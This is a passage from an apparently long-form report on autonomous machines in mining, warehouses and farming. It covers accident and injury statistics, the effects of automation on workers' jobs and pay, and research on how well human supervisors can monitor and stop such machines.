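Komatsu claims in *AHS and Safety*, a sponsored article in a mining magazine, that there have been "zero injuries related to autonomous haul trucks" since it launched the first ones in 2008. This is false of driverless trucks in general, because the water-cart driver and the three technicians at Jimblebar were all injured. Komatsu may mean only its own trucks. The regulator's report does not name the maker of the truck that hit the water cart.

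No death attributed to a driverless haul truck has come to light in English-language news and regulators' notices up to late 2026, or in reports from Chile, but there have been accidents. In August 2025 a union at Escondida, BHP's copper mine in Chile, said that one driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel and another had overturned (Reuters, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, 2025). The union, a frequent critic of BHP, reported no injuries. BHP said the collision with the shovel had exposed nobody to danger (version of the report by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues). A worker did die at Escondida in September 2026, but during maintenance, in an accident that the union linked to a front-end loader (Cambero and Madry, *World's largest copper mine halts operations after worker death*).

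People still die in and around crewed trucks. MSHA's *August 25, 2025 Fatality* (2025) and *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025), two alerts from the American mine safety regulator, each describe a miner whose truck went over the earth bank beside a haul road and into water. Driverless trucks would have prevented both deaths, but they might not have prevented one at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland in July 2026. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) reports that a passenger in a light vehicle died there in a collision with a crewed haul truck.

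A haul truck driver died in the United States on 6 July 2026 after colliding with another haul truck, but MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026) does not say whether the other truck had a driver.

Whether a record without deaths is impressive depends on how often crewed trucks have fatal incidents. Based on published fleet counts, driverless trucks outside China have worked roughly 10,000 truck-years, or 60 million hours at 6,000 hours a year. The true total is lower if the counts include "autonomous-ready" trucks that still had drivers. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. If the state had 1,000 crewed trucks in those years, working the same hours, the rate was one fatal incident in about 16 million hours. At that rate, the driverless trucks would be expected to have had about four, and the chance of having none would be 2%.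 If the state had 2,000 crewed trucks, the expected number falls to two, and the chance of none rises to about one in seven.

The absence of deaths is therefore encouraging, but without a reliable count of the hours that crewed trucks worked, it doesn't show that driverless trucks are safer. It also leaves out China, which has two-thirds of driverless mine trucks, because English-language and Chilean sources are a poor guide to what happens there. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched records of 91,957 injuries and near misses at American mines from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment, but this is weak evidence because the country had few such machines for most of that time.

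### From the pit to the field

Driverless trucks have clearly made mines safer for the people who used to drive them. Removing the driver should bring the same benefit with any machine that can shake, overturn or fall into water, such as a tractor. The evidence that driverless trucks have made mines safer for everyone else is weaker. It consists mainly of the two companies' collision figures, which depend on arrangements that few farms could copy.

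Nearly everyone who comes close to a moving haul truck is in a vehicle that transmits its position and has a trained driver with a permit. Underground mines are stricter and require people to leave an area, called an exclusion zone, while autonomous machines work in it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from loaders working in these zones, and they credit the zones in part for this. But staff have sometimes started machines while people were still working elsewhere in the same zone.

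In May 2019, an accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales showed what can happen without such protection. A semi-autonomous bulldozer was reversing to the start of its next push when an excavator moved into its path. No collision avoidance system was operating, and the person supervising the bulldozers was dealing with a fault on another one. The bulldozer pushed the excavator about a metre and a half into the rock face and kept pushing because the bulldozer had not reached its programmed position. It stopped after 14 seconds, when its tracks lost grip and the control system registered a fault. The excavator's operator was unhurt, but a person on foot would probably have died.

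A rambler crossing a field carries no transmitter and has never seen the map, so the tractor has to recognise them with its cameras. The mines' record contains very little evidence about how well machines do this. In the one regulator's report that involves people on foot, the trucks did not detect them. The mines' experience therefore applies fairly well to a warehouse floor that is closed to people, but a farm with a public footpath needs evidence from trials with people walking, crouching and standing in unexpected places.

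## What happens to the workers who stay and to those who are replaced?

The strongest humane argument for autonomous machines is that ordinary physical work injures people. Driverless trucks spared mine drivers many back, neck and shoulder injuries, and autonomous machines could do the same for people who lift boxes or drive tractors. American warehouses reported 4.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2025, twice the average for private employers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The rate for mining, quarrying and oil extraction, including illnesses, was 1.1.

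### What the work does to people's bodies

Overexertion, repetitive movement and similar strains caused 946,290 cases of lost or restricted work in American private industry in 2023 and 2024, more than any other cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published those figures in January 2026, puts the median case at 24 days, compared with 10 for contact injuries such as a blow from a falling object. The total includes injuries to nurses who lift patients, so warehouse robots could prevent only some of these cases.

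The official survey shows slightly fewer injuries in farming than in warehousing, but it leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees, and CDC, the American public health agency, says farm injuries often go unreported. Deaths are less likely to go uncounted. Construction Dive reports from the official count that farming, forestry and fishing had 475 deaths in 2024, or 20.9 per 100,000 full-time workers. The rate for all American workers was 3.3. In Great Britain, 29 people died in the same industries in 2025/26, according to the safety regulator, HSE. Seven of them were members of the public, including three children.

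Vehicles that overturned away from public roads killed 98 American workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), and tractors probably account for many of those deaths. Tractor overturns caused 1,412 farm deaths between 1992 and 2005, about 100 a year, according to CDC's *Preventing Death and Injury in Tractor Overturns with Roll-Over Protective Structures* (2009). A driverless tractor can overturn without killing a driver. A cheaper remedy is a roll bar and a fastened seat belt, which together prevent an estimated 99% of deaths and serious injuries in overturns, according to UNMC (2024), a medical centre in Nebraska. American makers have fitted roll bars to nearly all new tractors since the mid-1980s, so the most dangerous ones are old. A farmer who still drives a tractor from 1975 is unlikely to be among the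 first to buy a driverless one, so autonomy will probably prevent fewer of these deaths than the totals suggest.

Heat and cold killed 53 workers across all industries in 2024. Driverless tractors will do little to protect workers from heat, because most large modern tractors have air conditioning and the people who pick and weed by hand are at greatest risk. Weeding robots could help them more. The harm from pesticides is harder to assess because the census of workplace deaths excludes deaths from illness unless an injury caused the illness. It would not count a death from cancer caused by twenty years of spraying.

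### When the robot brings the shelf

Robert Morua used to walk 20 miles a night collecting products in a traditional Amazon warehouse. He is now a manager at a site where the products come to a picker who stands in one place, according to GeekWire.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, examined how robots affect warehouse injuries. They used data from more than 140 American Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made workers miss work, while minor ones, such as sprains, often led to lighter duties but no absence.

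The total number of injuries could rise or fall, depending on the starting mix of severe and minor ones. Suppose a traditional warehouse has six severe injuries and four minor ones per 100 workers each year. At the study's rates, a robotic warehouse would have fewer severe injuries (3.6) but more minor ones (7.1), for a total of 10.7 instead of 10.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase in minor injuries was especially large around Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers attribute the injuries at least partly to a faster pace, and suggest that less variety in the work also contributes. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some described targets two to three times higher than at other sites, and a routine so repetitive that they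 burned out or "zoned out".

However, whether an injury counts as severe or minor is partly up to the employer. A strained wrist is minor if the worker gets a light job the next morning, but severe if the worker stays at home. If robotic sites had more light jobs to offer, some injuries would be counted as minor instead of severe without anyone being better off. That might explain part of both changes, though it would not easily explain the peaks in the busiest weeks.

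Definitions also help explain a dispute over Amazon's safety record. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, says in *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* that company records obtained by the news organisation Reveal showed serious injuries were more common in robotic warehouses than in others between 2016 and 2019. Reveal counted restricted duties as serious, so its figure included many injuries that Burtch and colleagues would call minor. Amazon claims that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites in 2022. Both comparisons may also reflect differences in the warehouses' size, age or products.

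OnLabor, a labour law blog, cites a New York Times report that robots raised a typical worker's target from about 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400, which at the upper end leaves nine seconds per item. The warehouse also needs far fewer hours of picking to fill the same orders, so injuries per parcel can fall steeply even if injuries per worker rise. An owner who counts injuries per parcel will therefore consider the robots a great success, even though a picker's risk depends on the hours she works.

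Managers choose the target of 400 items an hour, and the robots don't require it. Managers could lower it, rotate people between tasks and still spare them the 20-mile walk. American safety inspectors have repeatedly found strain hazards at Amazon, which they attribute to the fast pace, long hours, heavy items and awkward movements. In a letter among the papers of the Senate HELP Committee, the company is accused of knowing how to reduce the injuries and deciding not to. Amazon says it is improving its processes and designs. But part of the return on the robots comes from the higher pace, so a company that slowed down would give up some of that return.

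### Safer factories, less healthy towns

Factories have used robots for much longer than warehouses have. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, by their exposure to industrial robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between one area and the average, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors that used few robots. That pattern makes it more likely that robots caused the reduction.

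The figures of 1.2 injuries and 16% imply a starting rate of about 7.5 injuries per 100 workers. American manufacturers now report 2.5 cases of injury and illness per 100, so a modern factory has fewer injuries left to prevent. VoxDev reports that Luo and colleagues (2025) also found that safety improved in Chinese cities as industrial robots spread.

The same American areas had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers in Germany over time and found no such harm to mental health. There, the same increase in exposure made jobs 4% less physical and reduced disability by 5%.

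The American injury rates cover only people who have jobs. If a welder loses his job to a robot and later dies from heavy drinking, the injury rate still improves, because he can no longer hurt his back at work.

### Deaths and serious injuries caused by robots

Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths by searching official records for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The total depends on the definition, and an earlier count by the same institute, NIOSH, found 61 between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Robot injuries have no standard code, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, so official counts are probably incomplete. South Korea had 355 casualties from robot accidents between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths, according to Asia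 Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

Maintenance was involved in 24 of Layne's 41 cases (59%), and in 16 of the 22 from 2005 onwards. Workers were often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed one worker who was removing debris from it. The pattern is similar for machines of all kinds in South Korean factories, where about 54% of entrapment accidents happen during repair, cleaning and other non-routine jobs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures*.

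Nobody knows what share of the deaths resulted from a machine's misjudgement, because Layne has no category for it. The share is probably small, because most of the robots appear to have been traditional industrial ones, which repeat a programmed movement whether or not someone is in the way.

Two other American sources cover mostly nonfatal injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed severe accidents that employers reported to the federal safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries.

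| Cases | Total | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the US, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Severe accidents in the US, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Injury claims in Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

In the severe accidents, stationary robots mainly cut off fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. In Ohio, annual claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and claims for eight or more days off work fell by 61%, even as robots became more common. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped. Their reviewers classed the robot as autonomous or automatic in only 34 claims, about 3%. These records are reassuring about well-guarded factory arms but contain very little evidence about machines that choose their own path among people.

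In 2023, a robot arm at a South Korean vegetable packing plant gripped a man and crushed him to death against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check this one. Police thought human error more likely than a fault in the robot, according to VOA Learning English's *Industrial Robot Crushes Worker in South Korea* (2023). Security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably set it off, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The death nevertheless became famous as an error of machine judgement. Sarkar (2023), in *South Korea robot crushes man to death*, reported that the robot had failed to distinguish the man from a box of vegetables. A police official rejected that account in the CBS News article, saying the machine was not sophisticated enough to confuse a person with a box.

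According to the police, the sensor detected a real box, but the robot had no way to recognise the man holding it. Learned perception might have saved him, so the case is a poor argument against machines that try to recognise people. It is a good argument for cutting the power before anyone goes near the robot.

A machine's error can also hurt people it never touches. In December 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors, found no mention of harm from AI in Amazon's annual reports before or after the accident.

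Autonomy tends to remove the routine part of a job and leave the interruptions. At U.S. Sugar, Herman Avalos still clears clogged discs by hand. Clearing jams, though a small part of most jobs, accounts for a large share of recorded robot deaths. A worker who looks after four machines may therefore do more of the most dangerous task than a driver who looked after one.

### Jobs, pay and posts that nobody wants

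Most research on robots and employment concerns factories. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that each extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found no significant fall in total employment across 17 countries, although low-skilled workers' share of it shrank. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that new service jobs in Germany fully offset the losses in manufacturing. Existing employees often moved to new tasks in the same plant, and the losses fell mostly on young people entering the labour market. This may be why Gihleb and colleagues found no damage to mental health in Germany.

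Robots do not have to reduce total employment, but the people who lose jobs are often not the ones who get the new jobs.

In U.S. Sugar's trial, one operator did the work of about five drivers. The company can cut the other four jobs without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer drivers next season. Amazon's workforce grew greatly while it was installing robots, because its sales also grew. But in October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 U.S. hires by 2033. Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete picture of its plans.

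Owners often say that the machines fill posts nobody wants, and in some places they have a point, because a machine that takes over from a 70-year-old with no successor displaces nobody. South Korea's farming districts have a shrinking, ageing workforce, according to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), and in Britain people over 65 made up half of the workers killed in farming, forestry and fishing in 2025/26.

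Farmworkers' advocates reply that nobody wants the jobs at the pay offered. The Indiana farm model gives this some support, since in its likely case the farmer could double drivers' wages and still do better with them than with autonomous machines.

History suggests that growers do not necessarily respond to a labour shortage by raising pay. At the end of 1964 the United States closed the bracero programme, which had brought in nearly half a million seasonal farmworkers from Mexico, partly to raise pay for Americans. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) found no measurable rise in farm wages. Growers bought machines where they could, as with tomatoes, and grew less of the crops they couldn't mechanise. Supporters of autonomy can conclude that Americans were never going to take those jobs, while critics can equally conclude that machines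 let growers avoid finding out what pay would have attracted them.

Organised opposition has usually been about the terms on which machines are introduced rather than the technology itself. In 1979 lawyers for farmworkers and small farmers sued the University of California over its research on mechanical harvesting, arguing that public money was helping large growers at their clients' expense. They won in 1987 but lost on appeal two years later. The Strategic Organizing Center complains that Amazon managers raised quotas when the robots arrived. Unions in California have also resisted removing operators from tractors.

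Employers' usual answer to displacement is retraining. Amazon promised in 2019 to spend $700 million on training 100,000 American employees. There is little independent evidence on what workers replaced by autonomous machines earn after retraining. The closest evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less than similar workers over the first four years, partly because many were studying. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found that workers who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual advantage had faded by the end. The programme offered long courses and income support, which a driver will not get from an employer that offers a few weeks of training on a new control system.

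### Who takes the risk and who takes the gain

Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told Fortune (2019) that people and robots work together more efficiently, which lets the company pass on lower costs to customers. That gain goes to customers and shareholders rather than to the workers at the picking stations.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this test, because most people who face the danger of cars also benefit from them. A driverless tractor meets it for Avalos if he keeps his job and his pay, since he has moved from a jolting cab to a trailer. It is harder to see how the tractor meets it for the drivers the company no longer needs, or for a child who lives beside the field.

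Supporters reply that the old arrangement fails the same test, because shoppers got cheap vegetables while tractor drivers died in overturns and pickers wore out their backs. Keeping a dangerous job is not obviously fairer to the person who does it. This reply is strong, but it justifies the machine only to people whose own risk falls. It does not justify a higher picking target or saving the cost of a guard.

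Consent is the usual way to make an unequal risk acceptable, but many people near robots are in a poor position to give it. Suresh and colleagues found that 98 of the Ohio claims, about one in eleven, came from agency workers in factories, who often don't know the workplace and have had too little safety training. In Japan, the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況* (2026) records that an agency worker leaned into a welding line in June 2025 to check the equipment. A transfer robot crushed the worker, who died in January 2026.

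Some workers are also helping to train their own replacements. According to Kim (2026), David Park, who has nine years of practice folding banquet napkins, folds them at the Lotte Hotel in Seoul with cameras strapped to his head, chest and hands so that a robot can learn the task. The fairness of this arrangement depends on whether an employee in his place could refuse and whether he gets a share of what the recordings earn.

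Workers' consent means more when they can bargain. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation, and the contract they ratified in 2025 still bars fully automated equipment. Few pickers or farmhands have that power. Consulting them would have to start with smaller matters, such as asking the people who clear jams where the machine should stop and how they can tell its power is off.

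Workers who stay also need to be able to stop a machine without being punished. A picker with a target of 300 items an hour who halts a robot for five minutes falls 25 items behind. A stop button is of limited use to her unless her employer also lowers the target.

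## Does a person watching the machine make it safer?

A stop button protects people only if somebody presses it in time. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is about to happen, decide to step in and press the button before the machine reaches anyone.

A tractor working at 10 km/h covers about 2.8 metres a second. If its cameras miss someone ahead and a remote supervisor takes five seconds to react, the tractor travels about 14 metres before the stop command goes out, and it needs more distance to brake. It will hit a person who was ten metres away at the start of those five seconds unless they get out of the way themselves.

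### Is five seconds realistic?

Most measurements of takeover time, the delay between a machine's alert and the person's response, come from partly automated cars. In the simulator experiment in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers took 3.12 seconds on average. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average of about 2.7 seconds from earlier work. It also describes tests in which two real cars gave a warning only about half a second before they left the lane.

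*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises earlier studies in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice, but most safely with seven, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30. Five seconds is therefore reasonable for an alert person who gets a warning, but optimistic for someone who is looking at a different machine.

| Machine | Speed | Distance in 3 seconds | In 5 seconds | In 16 seconds |
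|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmDroid weeding robot | 0.8 km/h | 0.7 m | 1.1 m | 3.6 m |
| Tractor | 10 km/h | 8 m | 14 m | 44 m |
| Mine haul truck | 40 km/h | 33 m | 56 m | 178 m |

The drivers were also sitting in the vehicle or in a simulator. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that a remote operator's awareness differs significantly from a driver's, and that the industry's standard categories of automation ignore the difference.

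Experiments with farm machines have concentrated on the warning. In *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025), 25 people supervised a simulated sprayer. In quiet surroundings, they responded faster to a visual warning with vibration than to one with sound. With tractor noise in the background, the type of warning made no difference. In a later experiment, reported in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025), people without farming experience responded faster to the warning with sound, so neither type is clearly better. Participants with farming experience who got the warning with sound judged the urgency of the problem correctly 86.7% of the time, so noticing an alarm did not guarantee understanding it.

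All these times are measured from an alert. When a tractor fails to detect a person, there is no alert, and the supervisor has to spot the danger on the video.

### The job that people do worst

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with process plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the job of monitoring. Designers automate whatever they can, and the operator does the rest, which is mostly watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs.

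People are bad at watching machines. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, she writes, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

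Supervisors also get worse at taking over. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced driver who has spent years watching may handle the machine like a beginner, and an emergency demands more skill than ordinary driving. Avalos drove tractors before he supervised them, but his successors may never have driven one. Bainbridge raised the same worry about industrial plants whose first supervisors had learned the process by running it by hand.

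Lisanne Bainbridge's most fundamental objection in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is that the owner installed the machine because it does the job better than a person, then asked a person to check it. Nobody can follow a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, so the supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. When a machine uses a neural network for perception, even its engineers cannot trace how the network reached its answer.

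Some of this matters less for a tractor than for an aircraft, because a tractor can simply stop, and pressing a stop button takes no driving skill. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. But stopping is not always safe, since a haul truck that brakes hard on a wet ramp may slide.

### Why reliable machines get less scrutiny

People check a machine less when it is usually right, a tendency called automation complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 people and a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had to catch the two or seven that the software missed.

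One group used software that missed the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, while the other group's software alternated between missing two and missing seven. The groups did about equally well in the first block. The people with variable software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection by the people with consistent software stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the group that had used consistent software improved but never caught up.

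It made no difference whether the consistent software missed two faults or seven. Within that range, people stopped checking because the software's performance never changed, a trait most buyers want in a machine.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also found that people who had nothing to do except monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do. But supervision is affordable in large part because the supervisor can do other work at the same time. The farmer in the GUSS brochure who mixes the next load while watching the screen is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer and manage the fuel.

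Real failures are also far rarer than those in the laboratory, where even the better software missed a fault every five minutes. In the earlier illustration, a tractor with the middle threshold missed one person in 20,000 hours. A supervisor with four such tractors would face one miss every 5,000 hours, or about once in two and a half years of full-time work. No experiment makes people wait that long for a failure, so the published detection rates probably overstate what a real supervisor would achieve.

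Much shorter waits also slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its actions was correct. The gaps between actions ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and participants reacted more slowly after longer gaps. They gave no answer in about one case in ten. The study was small and used a simulation, but a minute and a half is a short wait for someone supervising a tractor in an empty field.

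The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that this decline in attention occurs largely because laboratory researchers make people keep watch for no real purpose. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that researchers have also observed it in realistic automated driving and in military surveillance. Hancock may still be partly right, because someone who knows a colleague is working in the field has a better reason to watch than a volunteer watching gauges.

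### One person, several machines

A person supervising several machines may be attentive but busy with one when another needs help. Suppose each machine needs attention for 10% of its working time, the figure in the Indiana farm model, and that each does so independently of the others. When one of four tractors needs attention, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the other three already does. With eight machines, the chance is 52%.

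At Wilpinjong, a bulldozer pushed an excavator into a rock face while a trainee was supervising three bulldozers. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the main display showed four camera views of whichever bulldozer the trainee had selected, and a small side panel showed two views of each of the others. The approaching collision was visible in the side panel. The researchers consider the trainee's failure to notice it entirely understandable and blame the way the display presented the information.

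People in mine control rooms have even more to look after. One controller told researchers that each person looks after about 25 trucks on average, with one colleague updating the map, and called the work "relentless". If that controller did nothing but watch, each truck would get less than two and a half minutes an hour. But controllers also plan the trucks' work, deal with network failures and answer radios, telephones and people at the door. Workers in the pit can't tell when the controller is already talking to someone else.

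A study of several control rooms, cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, found that automation had made controllers' work harder, though they had expected it to make the work easier. Some went six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody could take over from them. Managers also made them write reports on events the system had already recorded. Such conditions drive people to leave, which increases the workload of those who stay.

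At the Northparkes mine in New South Wales, one person could control four underground loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. That number suits those loaders, which the operator fills by remote control before they drive off by themselves, and is not a general limit. The crews' role in choosing the number is a useful precedent.

### Do a person and a machine do better together?

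An inattentive supervisor could still be better than none. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most relevant general evidence, pooling 370 results from the 106 experiments mentioned earlier. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

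When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone (an effect size of 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (an effect size of 0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

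In more than 95% of the combinations in these experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, so the person could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A supervisor who can only stop the tractor cannot do that, so the experiments don't show that a supervisor makes a good tractor worse. An unnecessary stop usually wastes time without hurting anyone.

A supervisor who can also restart the machine can make it less safe. Suppose a tractor fails to stop for 1% of the people in its path, and a supervisor watching the video catches one in five of those cases. The failure rate falls to 0.8%. But if the same supervisor also wrongly restarts the tractor in 2% of the cases where it has stopped for a person, that adds almost two percentage points, bringing the total to about 2.8%. To do more good than harm, the supervisor would have to make fewer than one such mistake in about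 500 real stops, while most of the other stops are false alarms. Deere's rule that several reviewers must agree before a restart is a sensible precaution, though they may all misread the same blurred image.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That favours giving a supervisor a separate job, such as judging whether the ground is too wet, over having them repeat the machine's search for obstacles.

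Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 results are too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether people had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback, and those tended to report better joint results. The difference was clearest when people also received explanations. In those experiments, people and AI together scored 0.30 above the better of the two alone with feedback, and 0.31 below it without feedback. These are comparisons between different studies, so feedback may not be the cause.

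Supervisors of autonomous machines can easily see false stops, but misses may leave no trace. Supervisors could therefore learn on the job to dismiss alarms without learning to spot misses.

### What supervisors do well

Much of this evidence concerns the last few seconds before an accident, when people are worst at supervising. The case for supervisors rests mainly on problems that develop more slowly or that no designer foresaw.

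In May 2018, somebody at a Western Australian mine entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill. The drill followed its instructions, crossed a line of cones and entered an area where a crewed drill was working. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away. An automatic check against the boundary would have missed the error because the boundary was wrong. The workers could compare the drill's position with the cones, and the drill moved slowly enough for them to radio the control room in time.

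People can also apply what they learn from one machine to the others. When another drill hit a parked vehicle that October, staff shut down the whole autonomous fleet while they tested its hazard detection.

A remote supervisor loses some of the local knowledge that a driver has, and it is hard to replace. *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (2021) describes a tractor driver whom researchers watched by video link. At one point he said "rock" and put his hand on the cultivator controls. At quieter moments he checked his phone or looked at whether the crops and weeds were growing as he expected. People who supervise loaders from a control room can't feel a rough road and sometimes let the machines drive fast enough to damage themselves. Truck controllers depend on workers in the pit to tell them that a road is wet.

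At Northparkes, dust on the cameras and scanners kept stopping the automation. While the designers were considering on-board cleaning devices, the crews found a way to dump water on the sensors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat this kind of variability in how people work as a liability, although few of their own solutions would function without it.

Recovering a stopped machine is also mainly a human job, and it has risks. In October 2018, a worker restarted a halted haul truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck was not yet transmitting its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this. In 2014, a driver calibrating an autonomous truck apparently switched it to manual by mistake, and 15 seconds later it mounted the bank beside the road. A fair estimate of how many accidents supervisors prevent should subtract those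 they cause.

### Supervision in fact and in name

Whether a supervisor can make a machine safer depends mostly on how quickly a failure does damage. Bainbridge argues that a person can handle a failure if they can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure that does its damage within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that the system should not be built. By this rule, a supervisor can deal with a clogged disc, a flooded track or a drill heading slowly for the wrong area, but cannot be the main protection for someone a few metres in front of a tractor.

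Alarms need to be rare enough that operators keep paying attention to them. Operators at the Northparkes mine originally had to acknowledge a stream of fault messages meant for engineers. They grew so used to these messages that at least one operator failed to react to a critical error, and the mine then cut the number of messages. People watching a tractor may develop the same habit when about 99% of its stops are false alarms.

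Supervisors also need the authority to stop a machine when they have doubts, and like the warehouse picker, they will hesitate if a stop counts against their output. Being able to stop one machine is not enough when the problem is in software that all the machines share.

Operators keep the necessary skills through practice. Bainbridge suggests letting them run the process by hand briefly each shift, or training them on a simulator. In some highly automated underground coal mines, miners alternate between the surface control room and the coal face, so they stay familiar with conditions underground. Further automation will leave fewer underground jobs to rotate through. Bainbridge warns against staging failures on the working system to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending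 on training. An owner who bought the machines to save labour will be reluctant to pay for training on top of the supervisor's wage.

Without these conditions, the supervisor cannot prevent most collisions but can still be blamed for them. An owner can check whether supervision helps by counting in the logs how often a supervisor stopped a machine for a real hazard before its own sensors did. A count of zero after several years might mean that the machines missed nothing, or that nobody was really watching. Testing supervisors in a simulator, with a few people in the machine's path that its sensors fail to detect, would help to show which explanation is right.

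## Which safeguards can take the place of a human reviewer?

If a machine can reach someone before a supervisor can press the stop button, it needs a safeguard that acts faster than the supervisor. Engineers usually let the learned system choose the work and limit it with simple protective functions that people can test. For example, they can check that a robot stops when it goes too fast without knowing why its network steered it towards a shelf.

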